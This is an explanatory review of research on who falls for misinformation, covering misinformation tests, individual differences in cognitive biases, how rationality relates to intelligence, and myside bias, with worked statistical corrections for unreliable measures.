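Researchers have usually written their own sets of claims, which makes their results hard to compare. A team led by Rakoen Maertens, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, tried to solve this with a standard test, the Misinformation Susceptibility Test. Scientific American's *How Susceptible Are You to Misinformation?* describes the test, in which people sort 20 headlines into real and fake. Ten come from news reports, such as one about the king of Morocco appointing the head of a committee on poverty.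 A language model wrote the other ten, including "Certain Vaccines Are Loaded with Dangerous Chemicals and Toxins".

The developers hold that the test measures a general ability to tell real news from fake, which underlies two narrower abilities, recognising real headlines and recognising fake ones. The evidence for this general ability is weak. With only two narrower abilities, adding a general factor to the model is just another way of expressing the correlation between them. In an American sample of 3,479 people, that correlation was very small, so people who were good at spotting fake headlines were hardly better than others at recognising real ones. Allowing for the correlation reduced the model's misfit only from 1,027 to 1,022.

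There could still be a general ability to tell real headlines from fake ones, because people also differ in how readily they accept headlines. A sceptic spots many fakes and misses many real headlines, which would hide a positive link between spotting fakes and recognising real headlines. But the test's total score would then mix ability with readiness to accept headlines, and the statistics do not show that a single ability produces it.

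The way the developers chose the headlines also limits what the test can show about carry-over between domains. They started with 100 and dropped 43 because they fit the two factors poorly. This makes the test more consistent, but it probably also removed headlines that only people with special knowledge judge well. Because the developers kept headlines on which people's judgments were related, the test cannot show that people's judgments of claims in general are related.

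Giving the same people a second test provides more useful evidence. The developers asked 409 Americans to judge 30 claims about COVID-19 as well as the headlines. The two scores correlated at .58, so a person above the median on one test had about a 70% chance of being above the median on the other. The correlation between people's headline scores and their scores on the same test eight or nine months later was no higher. The .58 correlation may be slightly too high, because the developers had picked the 20 headlines using the same people's answers. The headlines also include a claim about vaccines, so the two tests overlap a little in subject. In another American sample of 510 people, headline scores correlated at .54 with one existing test of misinformation but at only .26 with another.

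Magda Osman, who heads research and analysis at Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, praised the research but told Scientific American that some headlines are not clearly true or false. According to one of the "real" headlines, Democrats support federal spending on scientific research more than Republicans do. Polls show that this is true of the public, but Republicans in Congress have outspent Democrats on some kinds of research, partly through the defence budget. A reader who knew this and took the headline to be about Congress could answer "fake" and be marked wrong.

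Osman also objected that the study did not show which topics different groups get wrong. For example, young people might do worse than their parents on COVID-19 but better on climate change. In a YouGov poll of 1,516 American adults, people under 45 averaged 12 correct answers out of 20 and older people averaged 15, but these averages don't show which kinds of headline made the difference. Maertens himself warned against relying on the score to judge an individual, since someone who gets 18 right may be no worse than someone who gets all 20.

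Rolfsen, writing for the University of British Columbia, reports that 66,242 people in 24 countries took the test for *Profiling misinformation susceptibility* (2025). Members of Generation Z, people with less education, conservatives and people who were not male were more likely to be misled. The political difference could partly reflect the choice of headlines, because at least three of the fake ones lean right. But in an American sample of 2,622 people, conservatives still did worse when researchers left those three out.

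Differences in scores between groups are weak evidence about whether skill in one subject carries over to others. If older people know more about politics and young people know more about technology, older people will score higher on a test with many political headlines, even if nobody has a general ability to tell true claims from false ones.

### Fifteen traits, two subjects

Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, looked for a general tendency by measuring the same 15 traits in two studies on different subjects and counting a link as reliable only if it appeared in both. The traits included five broad personality dimensions (such as openness and neuroticism), cognitive reflection, actively open-minded thinking, conspiracy mentality, self-esteem, narcissism and the need to belong.

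In the first study, 141 Democrats and 133 Republicans in the United States judged 80 political headlines. Half were true and half false, and half of each kind favoured each party. The second study had 222 participants, most of them British, of whom 122 favoured COVID-19 vaccines and 100 opposed them. They judged 80 statements about the vaccines, with the same balance of true and false, and for and against. True and false claims were harder to tell apart in politics. People accepted 46% of the true headlines and 28% of the false ones, compared with 66% and 24% of the vaccine statements, and average sensitivity was 0.52 for politics and 1.21 for vaccines.

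The balanced design also let the researchers measure myside bias, as the difference between each person's thresholds for claims that suited their side and claims that did not. For example, a Republican might accept 70% of true and 40% of false headlines that favour Republicans, but only 40% of true and 15% of false headlines that favour Democrats. This person tells true from false equally well in both sets, but has a threshold of −0.14 for their own side's headlines and 0.64 for the other side's, which gives a bias of 0.78. The average bias was 0.66 in the political study and 0.90 in the vaccine study.

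All three measures helped predict who would accept false claims. The researchers used each person's answers to the odd-numbered claims to predict their answers to the even-numbered ones, and the reverse, so that no answer was used to predict itself. In the political study, the acceptance threshold was a stronger predictor than truth sensitivity every time. A survey made up only of these false headlines would therefore have measured mainly how readily people accept political claims, and to a lesser extent how well they judge them. In the vaccine study, myside bias was the strongest predictor in three of the four comparisons.

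The table gives the correlations for the four traits reliably linked to truth sensitivity. Receptivity to nonsense is the tendency to find meaningless sentences profound.

| Trait | Sensitivity: politics | Sensitivity: vaccines | Threshold: politics | Threshold: vaccines | Myside bias: politics | Myside bias: vaccines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive reflection | .30 | .32 | .02 | −.01 | .11 | −.12 |
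| Actively open-minded thinking | .28 | .37 | .15 | .08 | .13 | −.12 |
| Receptivity to nonsense | −.25 | −.22 | −.14 | −.07 | −.25 | −.02 |
| Conspiracy mentality | −.14 | −.48 | −.23 | .06 | .01 | .26 |

People who checked their intuitive answers or valued contrary evidence were better at telling true claims from false ones about both vaccines and politics. The correlations were moderate. At .30, someone above the median in cognitive reflection has a 60% chance of being above the median in this ability. Conspiracy mentality mattered much more for vaccines than for politics, perhaps because false claims about vaccines more often involve a cover-up.

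None of the 15 traits reliably predicted the acceptance threshold or myside bias. The researchers had expected ten of them to be related to myside bias, for example because people with low self-esteem might defend their beliefs more strongly. Some links appeared in one study but were missing or reversed in the other. Each study tested 45 correlations, so chance would produce a few such links. The measures of threshold and bias had reliabilities between .70 and .91, so poor measurement is not a good explanation for the lack of reliable links. The two tendencies may depend on unmeasured traits or on the topic, as myside bias seems to.

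In an unplanned analysis, the researchers fitted a bifactor model to the four traits. The general factor, which they called reflective open-mindedness, was linked to truth sensitivity in both studies. The factors specific to each trait were linked to it only sometimes. This is evidence that one broad disposition helps people judge claims in two quite different subjects.

However, the two studies used different people. They show that the same traits go with good judgement about politics and about vaccines, but not that people who misjudge political headlines also misjudge claims about vaccines. The correlations could easily arise even if most of the skill in judging each subject were specific to that subject.

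The shared traits imply only a weak correlation between skill in politics and skill on vaccines. If cognitive reflection were the only link between the two skills, their correlation would be the product of cognitive reflection's correlations with each, .30 × .32, or about .10. Actively open-minded thinking gives the same figure. Correcting for the measures' low reliability raises both figures to about .17, so someone with above-median sensitivity in politics would have a 55% chance of being above the median on vaccines. The four traits together would imply a somewhat higher correlation, and other shared causes, such as general knowledge, could raise it further. But a correlation as high as the one estimated from Scherer's medical posts would need a large contribution from something besides these thinking styles.

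In *Susceptibility to misinformation as a function of motivated reasoning and news topic*, Bertolotti, Catellani and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 3,025 Italians to judge six headlines about the war in Ukraine, climate change or vaccines. People did better on Ukraine than on the two scientific subjects, although the researchers had chosen headlines of similar difficulty. Conspiracy mentality, right-wing views, populist distrust of scientists and a dislike of effortful thinking generally went with poorer judgement. Because each person saw headlines on only one subject, the study shows average performance on each subject but not whether the same people do badly on all three.

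### Judging headlines with a number in mind

If people accept false claims because they do not stop to think, making it harder to think should lead them to accept more of them. Puebla, Ferrer-Urbina and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation*, tested this with 634 people at five Chilean universities, almost all of them students. Each judged 32 headlines about COVID-19, half of them true. Participants judged 16 of the headlines while holding a five-digit number in memory, and for the other 16 they recalled the number before seeing the headline.

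The extra task made things harder. People recalled an average of 4.2 digits instead of 4.9 and took 8.7 seconds per headline instead of 8.0. But they accepted about the same share of false headlines (9.2% while remembering the number and 8.4% without it), and neither truth sensitivity nor the acceptance threshold changed significantly.

The result is weak evidence against the idea that careless thinking causes the errors, because the headlines were too easy for distraction to make much difference. Participants accepted about nine in ten of the true headlines and fewer than one in ten of the false ones. They also answered in late 2023, after years of public argument about masks and vaccines. Many probably remembered the right answers, which takes less thought than working them out.

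Puebla's team measured unfounded beliefs and judgement in the same people, which makes the study more informative about the link between them. Students who believed more in pseudoscience, conspiracy theories or the paranormal were worse at telling true headlines from false ones. These beliefs were less strongly linked to the threshold for accepting a headline as true, and the team concluded that they affect judgement mainly through sensitivity, the ability to tell true from false.

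Part of that difference comes from measurement error. Scores on the odd-numbered and even-numbered headlines correlated at .40 for sensitivity but only at .21 for the threshold. The standard formula for doubling a test's length gives reliabilities of about .57 and .34 for the full set of headlines. The table shows the correlations before and after correcting for this unreliability.

| Belief | Sensitivity, measured | Threshold, measured | Sensitivity, corrected | Threshold, corrected |
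|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudoscience | −.37 | −.18 | −.48 | −.30 |
| Conspiracy theories | −.30 | −.17 | −.39 | −.30 |
| The paranormal | −.22 | −.11 | −.29 | −.19 |
| Receptivity to nonsense | −.21 | −.19 | −.27 | −.33 |

After the correction, the links with the threshold are closer in strength to those with sensitivity, and for receptivity to nonsense their order reverses. Students with unfounded beliefs seem to be worse at recognising true claims and more willing to accept claims in general. The correction is rough because the low reliabilities it uses are uncertain.

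The pseudoscience and conspiracy questions resemble headlines about miracle cures and secret plots, which may explain some of their correlations. The paranormal is much less related to COVID-19, so its weaker link is better evidence that poor judgement carries over from one subject to another. Someone above the median in paranormal belief has a 57% to 59% chance of being below the median at telling true COVID-19 headlines from false ones.

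## Tests of reasoning errors

A person may accept a false headline because they know too little, trust the wrong source or reason badly, and a true-or-false test doesn't show which. Psychologists have tried to isolate reasoning with short problems that contain all the information needed for a good answer. Many of these problems measure cognitive biases, systematic departures from a standard such as logic or probability theory. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman began this research in the early 1970s and attributed the errors to heuristics, mental shortcuts that often work but sometimes mislead. If errors of reasoning have a common cause, people prone to one bias should also be prone to the others.

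### Scoring a bias for each person

Anchoring is the tendency to pull a numerical estimate towards a number one has just seen. *Dimensions of decision-making* (Ceschi, Costantini and colleagues, 2019) asked 289 Italian students whether African countries make up more or less than 65% of the members of the United Nations, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. Later the students answered again after seeing a different number. If a student estimates 45% after seeing 65 and 25% after seeing 10, the estimates differ by 20 points. The student's anchoring score is the sum of these differences over five questions.

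Framing is the tendency to judge the same facts differently when the wording changes. For example, shoppers may prefer minced beef labelled "80% lean" to the same beef labelled "20% fat". To score framing, researchers have each person rate both versions, usually some time apart, and record the difference.

Base-rate neglect means ignoring how common something is and relying on a description instead. In *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021) told participants that a sample of 1,000 people contained 996 women and 4 men, then gave them a description of someone drawn at random from the sample. The description fitted a male stereotype. Many people answer that the person is a man, but the description would have to be 249 times as likely to fit a man as a woman for the person to be equally likely to be either. The score is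 the number of such questions a person gets right.

The sunk cost fallacy is the tendency to continue with something because of the money, time or effort already spent on it, as when someone sits through a film they dislike because the ticket was expensive. Researchers usually measure it by presenting several such stories and adding up how strongly each person leans towards continuing.

Early experiments rarely produced individual scores. When one group sees the "lean" label and another sees the "fat" label, researchers can tell that the wording matters on average, but not which people it swayed. To compare people, researchers must give everyone both versions and hope that participants do not notice the connection.

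### One factor or several

The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West reported in 1998 that students who did well on one kind of reasoning problem tended to do better on others. The problems included judging whether syllogisms were valid and evaluating other people's arguments. The correlations were about .2 to .4.

In 2007, Wändi Bruine de Bruin, Andrew Parker and Baruch Fischhoff found further support with the Adult Decision-Making Competence battery, a set of six tasks that measure how well people resist framing and sunk costs, apply decision rules, recognise social norms, judge the limits of their own knowledge and give consistent estimates of risk. One factor summarised the six scores reasonably well. People with low scores also reported more bad outcomes in their lives, even when the researchers controlled for fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

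However, the battery leaves out many classic biases. Ceschi's team points out that applying decision rules and recognising social norms are hard to describe as biases. Picking the product that meets a list of requirements resembles a school exercise, so part of what the six tasks share may be the ability to follow instructions carefully.

Berthet, Autissier and de Gardelle (2022), in *Individual differences in decision-making*, tested whether the single factor would still appear across a wider range of tasks. They added four bias tasks to the original six and made sure the scores were reliable enough. The six tasks alone still formed one factor, but two factors described the ten tasks best. The researchers called these factors mindware gaps and contaminated mindware, using Stanovich's term "mindware" for the rules and strategies for thinking that people learn. A mindware gap is a missing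 rule, such as not knowing how to combine two probabilities. Contaminated mindware is a learned rule or belief that leads to errors.

Teovanovic, Knezevic and Stankov (2015), in *Individual differences in cognitive biases*, found even weaker links between biases. They wrote new tests of seven biases and gave them to 243 undergraduates. The tests covered anchoring, base-rate neglect, sunk cost, overconfidence, belief bias (accepting an invalid argument because its conclusion is believable), hindsight bias (thinking, once the answer is known, that one would have predicted it) and outcome bias (judging a decision by how it turned out). On average, irrelevant information swayed people on every test. Yet the correlations between the biases were below .20, so someone above the median on one bias had at most a 56% chance of being above it on another. A factor analysis produced two factors, but the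 researchers doubted that other samples would yield the same two.

Ceschi's team measured 17 biases and found three groups of them, uncorrelated with one another. One group consisted largely of errors about probability and another largely of errors related to anchoring. In the third group, students who were more prone to the sunk cost fallacy, and to overvaluing things because they owned them, were less prone to excessive optimism and to rating themselves better than average. The three groups accounted for 32.1% of the variation in scores. Three such groups would account for about 18% even if all 17 tasks were completely unrelated, and somewhat more in a sample of this size.

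Studies of small student samples might miss a general factor that exists in the wider population. Ruggeri, Ashcroft-Jones and colleagues (2023), in *The persistence of cognitive biases in financial decisions across economic groups*, tested nearly 5,000 people in 27 countries for ten biases. Among the 3,346 people included in the correlation analysis, the biases were not highly correlated, except for two closely related errors, overestimating one's own performance and overrating it relative to other people's.

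Participants showed an average of 3.23 biases, with a standard deviation of 1. These figures seem to cover the eight biases that the researchers scored as simply present or absent, each of which appeared in 28% to 70% of participants. If the eight were independent, the standard deviation would be about 1.3. If every pair correlated at .2, it would be about 2, because some people would show many biases and others hardly any. The reported standard deviation is therefore too small for a shared susceptibility of that size. But scoring each bias only as present or absent is crude, which makes correlations smaller.

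In both studies in *Normative responding on cognitive bias tasks*, Erceg, Galić and Bubić found that one factor described the bias tasks better than several did, but it accounted for only a modest part of the variation. They concluded that the tasks have very little in common. Berthet (2021) reviewed the field and drew a similar conclusion, because correlations between biases were generally low and factor analyses usually needed at least two factors.

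Researchers have found clearer signs of a common cause within a single bias. Berthet, Teovanović and de Gardelle (2024) gave 200 people nine tasks that measured confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already thinks. They divided the bias into components and measured each with three kinds of experiment. A person's scores for the same component in different experiments agreed more closely than their scores for different components in the same experiment. The tasks therefore seem to measure something real about the person, at least partly.

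Two tests of the same bias can also give different results. Burgoyne's team used a second measure of base-rate neglect, with problems about medical tests and similar evidence. In one problem, 1% of people have skin cancer, and a test detects 99.5% of cases but wrongly gives a positive result for 0.5% of healthy people. Participants estimated the chance that a patient with a positive result has cancer. Among 100,000 people, 995 of the 1,000 with cancer test positive, and 495 of the 99,000 healthy people also test positive. The chance is 995 out of 1,490, or about 67%.

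People who did well on the other reasoning tests and on the intelligence tests did slightly worse on these base-rate problems. This may be partly because a guess can be closer to the correct answer than an answer based on partial understanding. Someone who notices the accuracy of the test described in the problem but overlooks the base rate will answer 99.5%, which is further from the correct answer of 67% than a guess of 50% is. Burgoyne's team left these problems out of their later analyses because including them would have made a rationality factor hard to interpret.

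### What unreliable tests can hide

Low correlations between biases could mean that the biases are separate or that the tests are poor. A test score combines a stable part, which reflects the person, with chance error. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the stable part, and researchers usually estimate it from how closely people's answers to the different questions agree. Chance errors on one test are unrelated to those on another, so they lower the measured correlation between the tests. The correction for unreliability undoes this by dividing the measured correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities.

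Teovanović's team reported correlations below .20, with reliabilities above .70 for all the biases except hindsight bias. Taking .20 and .70 as the values gives the largest true correlation that fits these limits:

true correlation = .20 / √(.70 × .70) = .20 / .70 ≈ .29

If two biases correlate at .29, someone above the median on one has a 59% chance of being above the median on the other, compared with 56% at a correlation of .20. If a strong general factor accounted for half of the stable variation in every bias, the true correlations would all be .50, and tests with a reliability of .70 would show correlations of .35. For a true correlation of .50 to appear as .20, the reliability of both tests would have to be as low as .40.

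*The heuristics-and-biases inventory* (Berthet and de Gardelle, 2023) collects the reliabilities reported for such tests. The table shows the figures for the seven biases that Teovanović's team measured.

| Bias | Number of questions | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | 21 | .94 |
| Outcome bias | 10 pairs | .83 |
| Anchoring | 24 | .77 |
| Belief bias | 8 | .76 |
| Sunk cost | 8 | .76 |
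| Base-rate neglect | 10 | .71 |
| Hindsight bias | 14 | .66 |

For most pairs of tests, the correction is smaller than in the worked example. For example, a measured correlation of .20 between overconfidence and outcome bias would rise only to .23. In *Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases*, a short account of the study for a philosophy blog, Teovanović concludes that measurement error had no major effect on the result.

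Answers given in a single sitting can agree with one another because of a person's mood or strategy that day. Berthet and de Gardelle found only two studies that tested people twice, and scores in those studies were less consistent than the table suggests. The correlation between the first and second occasions was .63 for anchoring, .61 for sunk cost, .58 and .45 for framing, and .47 and .54 for overconfidence. If being "prone to bias" means being consistently prone to it over time, these are the relevant reliabilities. With a reliability of .60 for both tests, a measured correlation of .20 implies a true correlation of .33, which is still far below what a strong general factor would produce.

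For some biases, the tests are too poor to settle the matter. Across the studies in the inventory, the reliability of framing tests ranged from .17 to .85 and that of sunk cost tests from .03 to .76. Framing is hard to measure partly because the score is a difference between two answers. Suppose that people's ratings of beef with the "lean" label have a reliability of .80, that their ratings of beef with the "fat" label do too, and that the two sets of ratings correlate at .60 because some people simply like beef more than others. If both sets vary equally, subtracting one from the other removes the liking for beef but keeps the chance errors:

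reliability of the difference = (.80 − .60) / (1 − .60) = .50

Suppose that 250 people take a framing test with a reliability of .24 and a sunk cost test with a reliability of .39, both values from the inventory, and that the scores correlate at .10. Correcting for unreliability gives a true correlation of .33. But with 250 people, a measured correlation of .10 is compatible with values from about −.02 to .22, which become about −.1 to .7 after correction. Researchers could not tell from such a study whether the two biases are unrelated or have a strong common cause.

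Readers cannot apply the correction to many studies, because those studies do not report reliability. Of the 78 studies in the inventory that used several questions per bias, only 14 reported it. For eleven biases, researchers have only ever used a single question, so they cannot check whether answers to different questions agree. The published reliability figures may also be too high, since researchers are less likely to publish a test that failed.

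In Burgoyne's study, correcting for unreliability does reveal a strong link. Besides the problems about samples of men and women, participants solved problems like the famous one about Linda, whose description suggests a feminist activist. They had to say whether Linda is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Many choose the second answer, but it cannot be more likely than the first, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Scores on the two kinds of problem correlated at .49. Given their reliabilities of .46 and .69, this implies a true correlation of about .87.

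The team also used a card problem in which four cards show A, D, 4 and 7. The participant must choose the two cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with an A on one side has an even number on the other. The right cards are A and 7, because only a card with an A and an odd number can break the rule. After correction, success on the card problems correlated at only .43 with success on the Linda problems and .34 with success on the problems about samples. Errors about probability were thus closely linked to each other and more weakly linked to this error of logic. However, participants solved an average of only 0.74 out of ten card problems, which makes these problems a poor way to compare people.

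### Whether the common part is intelligence

General intelligence, the common factor behind scores on tests of mental ability, could account for whatever different biases share. Burgoyne's team designed their study to test this. They recruited 352 people aged 18 to 35 from the Georgia Institute of Technology and the city of Atlanta, and analysed the scores of the 331 whose data were complete enough. About half of those 331 had never been to college. Over several two-hour sessions, the participants completed the reasoning problems and ten tests of fluid intelligence, working memory (holding information in mind while using it) and attention control (keeping to a goal despite distractions).

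The team estimated a rationality factor from three of the reasoning tests and an intelligence factor from the ten ability tests. The two factors correlated at .54. Because factors leave out the chance errors in individual tests, this figure needs no further correction for them. At that correlation, someone above the median in intelligence would have a 68% chance of being above the median in rationality. A model that treated rationality as nothing but intelligence, with a correlation of 1, fitted the data significantly worse.

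A bifactor model gave similar results. The general factor accounted for 20% of the variation in scores on the Linda problems, 10% on the problems about samples and 4% on the card problems. A factor specific to the three reasoning tests accounted for a further 53%, 23% and 7%. But the specific factor mostly reflects skill with probability, and the tests have a similar format, so it may measure whether someone has learned a few rules of probability rather than a general tendency to be rational.

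Other researchers have reported links of similar size. Burgoyne's team reported that scores on the decision-making competence battery correlated at .61 with a test of abstract patterns and at .50 with reading comprehension. A combined score on Stanovich and West's reasoning tasks correlated at .53 with scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test. The highest correlation, .695, was between a brief test of vocabulary and analogies and the longest reasoning test, a battery of 20 subtests that Stanovich, West and Toplak published in 2016 as a measure of rational thinking.

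Timothy Bates, a psychologist at the University of Edinburgh, argues that rationality and intelligence are the same trait. *Twin study suggests rationality and intelligence share the same genetic roots* (Dolan, 2025) describes how he analysed the test scores of 1,570 identical and fraternal twins in Australia. The twins had taken the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of trick questions that includes the bat-and-ball problem, and tests of vocabulary, numerical reasoning and patterns in sequences. Identical twins share nearly all their genes and fraternal twins about half, so if identical twins' scores are more alike, genes probably influence the scores.

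Bates concluded that the trick problems are "really a great little IQ test". He found that genes strongly influenced both kinds of score and that much of the overlap between the two was genetic. Adding a separate factor for rationality did not help explain the scores.

Bates and Burgoyne's team got different results mainly because they measured rationality differently. Bates used only the trick problems, which require some arithmetic, so their close link with a test of numerical reasoning is unsurprising. Burgoyne's team used problems about probability and logic. The result for trick problems may not apply to other errors. Among the students Teovanović's team tested, all the correlations between the seven biases and the measures of intelligence and cognitive reflection were below .25. Anchoring, for example, is hard to predict. Teovanović notes in *Individual Differences in Anchoring Effect*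 that the early studies found no trait that consistently went with it.

In two studies, Erceg, Galić and Bubić tested how their weak general factor correlated with fluid intelligence, numeracy (skill with numbers and risks), personality, actively open-minded thinking, and conspiracy and superstitious thinking. Numeracy and actively open-minded thinking were its strongest correlates in both studies, so the factor seems to combine an ability with an attitude.

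This weakens the idea that trick problems measure a special habit of checking one's intuitions. Erceg, Galić and Ružojčić (2020) had earlier reported in *A reflection on cognitive reflection* that largely the same traits explained scores on the trick problems and scores on a numeracy test with no tempting wrong answers. But in the larger study by Meyer and colleagues, trick problems predicted beliefs better than ordinary mathematics problems did, which gives the idea some support.

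Glöckner and Jekel (2026), in *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes*, studied choices that involve no misleading intuition. Each of the 249 participants made 250 choices that required combining several uncertain clues, and 16 choices between gambles. People who did better on the trick problems also made more rational choices on these tasks. The same mathematical model best described the choices of both high and low scorers, but the high scorers appeared to go through the same process more efficiently and consistently.

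Stanovich argues that rationality is more than intelligence because intelligence tests miss part of what rational people do. He distinguishes the ability to carry out a line of reasoning from the tendency to notice that one is needed. Intelligence tests mostly measure the ability, since their problems rarely tempt people with a quick wrong answer. Someone with strong reasoning ability may still accept the first answer that occurs to them.

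There is modest evidence for this distinction. Burgoyne and colleagues cite a study by West, Toplak and Stanovich in which thinking dispositions, such as open-mindedness, explained 3% of the variation in reasoning scores beyond what SAT scores explained. They also cite research by Simon Jackson and colleagues, who found that fluid intelligence, being slow to feel confident, and demanding more evidence before deciding together fully explained why people's scores on different reasoning tests correlated. The last two traits are close to what Stanovich means by a tendency to reflect.

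Twin studies can also give different results when they measure people's tendency to think rationally instead of their ability. *Heritability of preferred thinking styles and a genetic link to working memory* examines people's preference for rational thinking. It attributes 34% of the differences between people to genes and 66% to experiences that twins do not share, though one of its two analyses gave ambiguous results.

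Some biases seem to depend little on intelligence. The best known is myside bias, to which smarter people are about as prone as others. Stanovich is therefore right that intelligence tests leave something out. But these biases are also nearly unrelated to one another, so the tests seem to miss many separate tendencies rather than a second general ability. This need not contradict Stanovich's view. Teovanović wrote that it would be a mistake to assume one strong dimension of rational behaviour, and that Stanovich and West had never done so.

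### From bias tasks to beliefs and life outcomes

Even a good measure of someone's reasoning errors may reveal little about their beliefs. A bias task gives all the relevant information in a paragraph, and the person has no stake in the answer. A belief about vaccines also depends on whom the person trusts, what they have read and what their friends think.

Few researchers have given the same people a wide range of bias tasks and questions about unfounded beliefs. Erceg, Galić and Bubić measured both and found that their bias factor was less strongly related to conspiracy and superstitious thinking than to numeracy and open-mindedness. A single bias also does not seem to predict every kind of unfounded belief. In *Individual differences in epistemically suspect beliefs*, proneness to belief bias predicted mainly pseudoscientific beliefs.

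Most of the available figures concern trick problems. In the study by Scherer and colleagues, the strongest correlation between scores on these problems and belief in false health posts was −.26. Someone who scored above the median on the problems thus had at most a 58% chance of being below the median in belief in false posts. Hubeny and colleagues found only slightly stronger links between trick problems and truth sensitivity.

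For other biases, the link is probably weaker still. Teovanović's team found correlations below .25 between the trick problems and sunk cost. If cognitive reflection were the only thing connecting sunk cost errors with belief in false health posts, the correlation between them would be at most .25 × .26, or about .07. A person more prone than average to sunk cost errors would then have at most a 52% chance of being more likely than average to believe false health posts. Other traits could strengthen the link, but only if they were strongly related to both.

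Bias tasks also have a mixed record of predicting how people's lives turn out. Ruggeri's team designed their study to test whether biases help to keep people poor. They compared adults on low incomes with adults who had grown up in disadvantaged households but had above-average financial well-being. Among these 1,458 people, neither group was more prone to any of the ten biases. The decision-making competence battery did predict bad outcomes, and low scores on its version for young people were associated with juvenile delinquency.

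Intelligence may predict some beliefs better than individual biases do, at least when people can work out the answer from facts about themselves. The University of Bath's *New IQ research shows why smarter people make better decisions* describes a study that compared English people's estimates of their chances of living to various ages with official life tables. The participants were over 50, and the analysis allowed for differences in health and lifestyle. People with low IQs made errors more than twice as large as those of people in the top 2.5%. General ability may have mattered so much because the task didn't require anyone to resist a rumour or distrust a friend.

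## Political beliefs and myside bias

Many people have a side to defend on abortion, taxes or climate change, unlike when they estimate their own life expectancy. On such issues they tend to show myside bias, judging evidence in a way that favours what they already believe. Keith Stanovich argues that this bias is an exception among biases. In his Quillette essay *The Bias that Divides Us* (2020), which presents the argument of his book of the same name, he writes that people who show a lot of myside bias are no less intelligent, educated or open-minded than people who show little. He also writes that a person who is very biased on one issue is no more likely than anyone else to be very biased on another. If so, how biased someone is about abortion does not predict how biased they will be about the minimum wage.

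Stanovich contrasts myside bias with other biases, which he says tend to occur together and to be weaker in intelligent people. The contrast is smaller than he suggests, because Teovanović's team found only weak links among seven other biases, and between those biases and intelligence. His claim that myside bias on one issue does little to predict myside bias on another is more unusual. With anchoring, people who are strongly swayed by one question tend to be swayed by others, whatever the subject.

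### How researchers measure it

In 2003 Maggie Toplak and Stanovich published a study in which 112 university students wrote arguments for and against three controversial proposals. One was that students should pay the full $12,000 a year that their education cost, instead of the $3,500 they were paying. A student who favoured this and wrote five arguments for it and two against would show a myside bias of three. The Wright Initiative's *Myside bias example*, a web page about this research, reports that students wrote more arguments for their own side on all three issues. Cognitive ability did not predict the size of the bias, and a student's bias on one issue was not associated with their bias on the others.

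With 112 students, a correlation below about .19 would not be statistically significant, so the study cannot rule out a weak link. Each score was also the difference between two small counts, and such differences usually contain a lot of chance error. If the scores' reliability was .50, a true correlation of .30 between issues would have appeared as .15, and the researchers could easily have missed it. A true correlation of .50 would have appeared as .25, and they would probably have detected it in at least one of the three pairs of issues.

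The students' bias fell with each year at university, even when the researchers controlled for age and cognitive ability. This is hard to reconcile with Stanovich's later statement that education makes no difference. But university essays give students practice at listing arguments on both sides, so students in later years may have been better at the exercise without being fairer in their own opinions.

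Stanovich and Richard West used a more natural method, asking people for their opinions without telling them to be fair. Smokers, for example, were less likely than non-smokers to accept that second-hand smoke is harmful. According to the Wright Initiative's page, two 2007 experiments with more than 1,400 students made eight such comparisons and gave very little evidence that students of higher cognitive ability were less biased.

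In another of their experiments, one group of Americans read that a German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill people in the other vehicle, and 78% thought the United States should ban it. A second group read the same figures about the Ford Explorer, an American car, and only 51% thought Germany should ban it. The figures were real for the Explorer. Participants above the median in intelligence favoured their own country as much as those below it. Intelligence does help when people are told to set their opinions aside, so more intelligent people may be better able to reason impartially but no quicker to notice that they should.

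Experiments like the one about cars cannot measure an individual's bias, because each participant sees only one version. They can show that intelligence makes no difference to the bias, but not whether people who are biased on one issue are also biased on another. There is therefore less evidence on that question than on intelligence. A review chapter, *The Elusive Search for Individual Differences in Myside Thinking* (2022), concludes that in most circumstances myside bias generalizes very little from one issue to another.

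Political side doesn't seem to predict the strength of myside bias either. Peter Ditto and colleagues combined 41 experiments with more than 12,000 participants and found that liberals and conservatives were about equally biased. *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (Ditto, Clark and colleagues, 2019) acknowledges that critics said the selection of experiments favoured this result. The critics also argued that the experiments measured reasonable use of prior beliefs. This objection applies to much of this research.

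### Whether the bias belongs to the person or the belief

Stanovich suggests that researchers look for the source of myside bias in beliefs instead of believers, because some beliefs reliably produce more of it than others, whoever holds them. He borrows the idea of a meme, a unit of culture that spreads from person to person somewhat as genes spread through a population. A belief can become common because it makes its holders reject contrary ideas, even if it is false or does them no good.

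To explain which beliefs lead to myside bias, Stanovich and Toplak distinguish testable beliefs, such as that health care is the second-largest item in the American federal budget, from distal beliefs, such as that Americans spend too much on health care. Facts can influence a distal belief but cannot settle it. When a distal belief expresses a person's values, it often becomes a conviction, which the person holds with emotion and regards as part of who they are. For example, someone told that roses on another planet are always brown would accept it, but would start to argue if told that left-handed people there are morally inferior.

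This could explain why open-minded thinking scores predict so many other errors but not myside bias. Setting aside a tempting answer to a puzzle takes far less detachment than setting aside a conviction. In a study by Dan Kahan and Jonathan Corbin, liberals and conservatives with high open-mindedness scores disagreed about climate change more than those with low scores did. A later study did not replicate that result, but it also found no sign that open-minded people were less divided.

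Hubeny's team found, however, that people differed consistently in their myside bias within politics and within the subject of vaccines. If the strength of the bias depended only on the belief, the scores of people on the same side of an issue would differ only by chance. The bias may instead depend on how committed a particular person is to a particular belief. One voter may be strongly committed to a position on abortion but not on taxes, while a neighbour is the reverse.

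Jonathan Baron, the psychologist who first described actively open-minded thinking, offers a similar explanation. He thinks people can sincerely endorse its standards and follow them on most subjects, but abandon them on subjects where they have strong commitments. In *Generality of individual differences in actively open-minded thinking*, Baron and Streicher tested whether people at least endorse the standards consistently. In four studies with 108 to 166 adults each, participants read about 20 or 32 situations, such as choosing a flatmate, publishing a hypothesis about a disease or buying a birthday gift. They said whether the person in each should look for drawbacks in the favoured option, and whether that person should look for reasons to prefer another.

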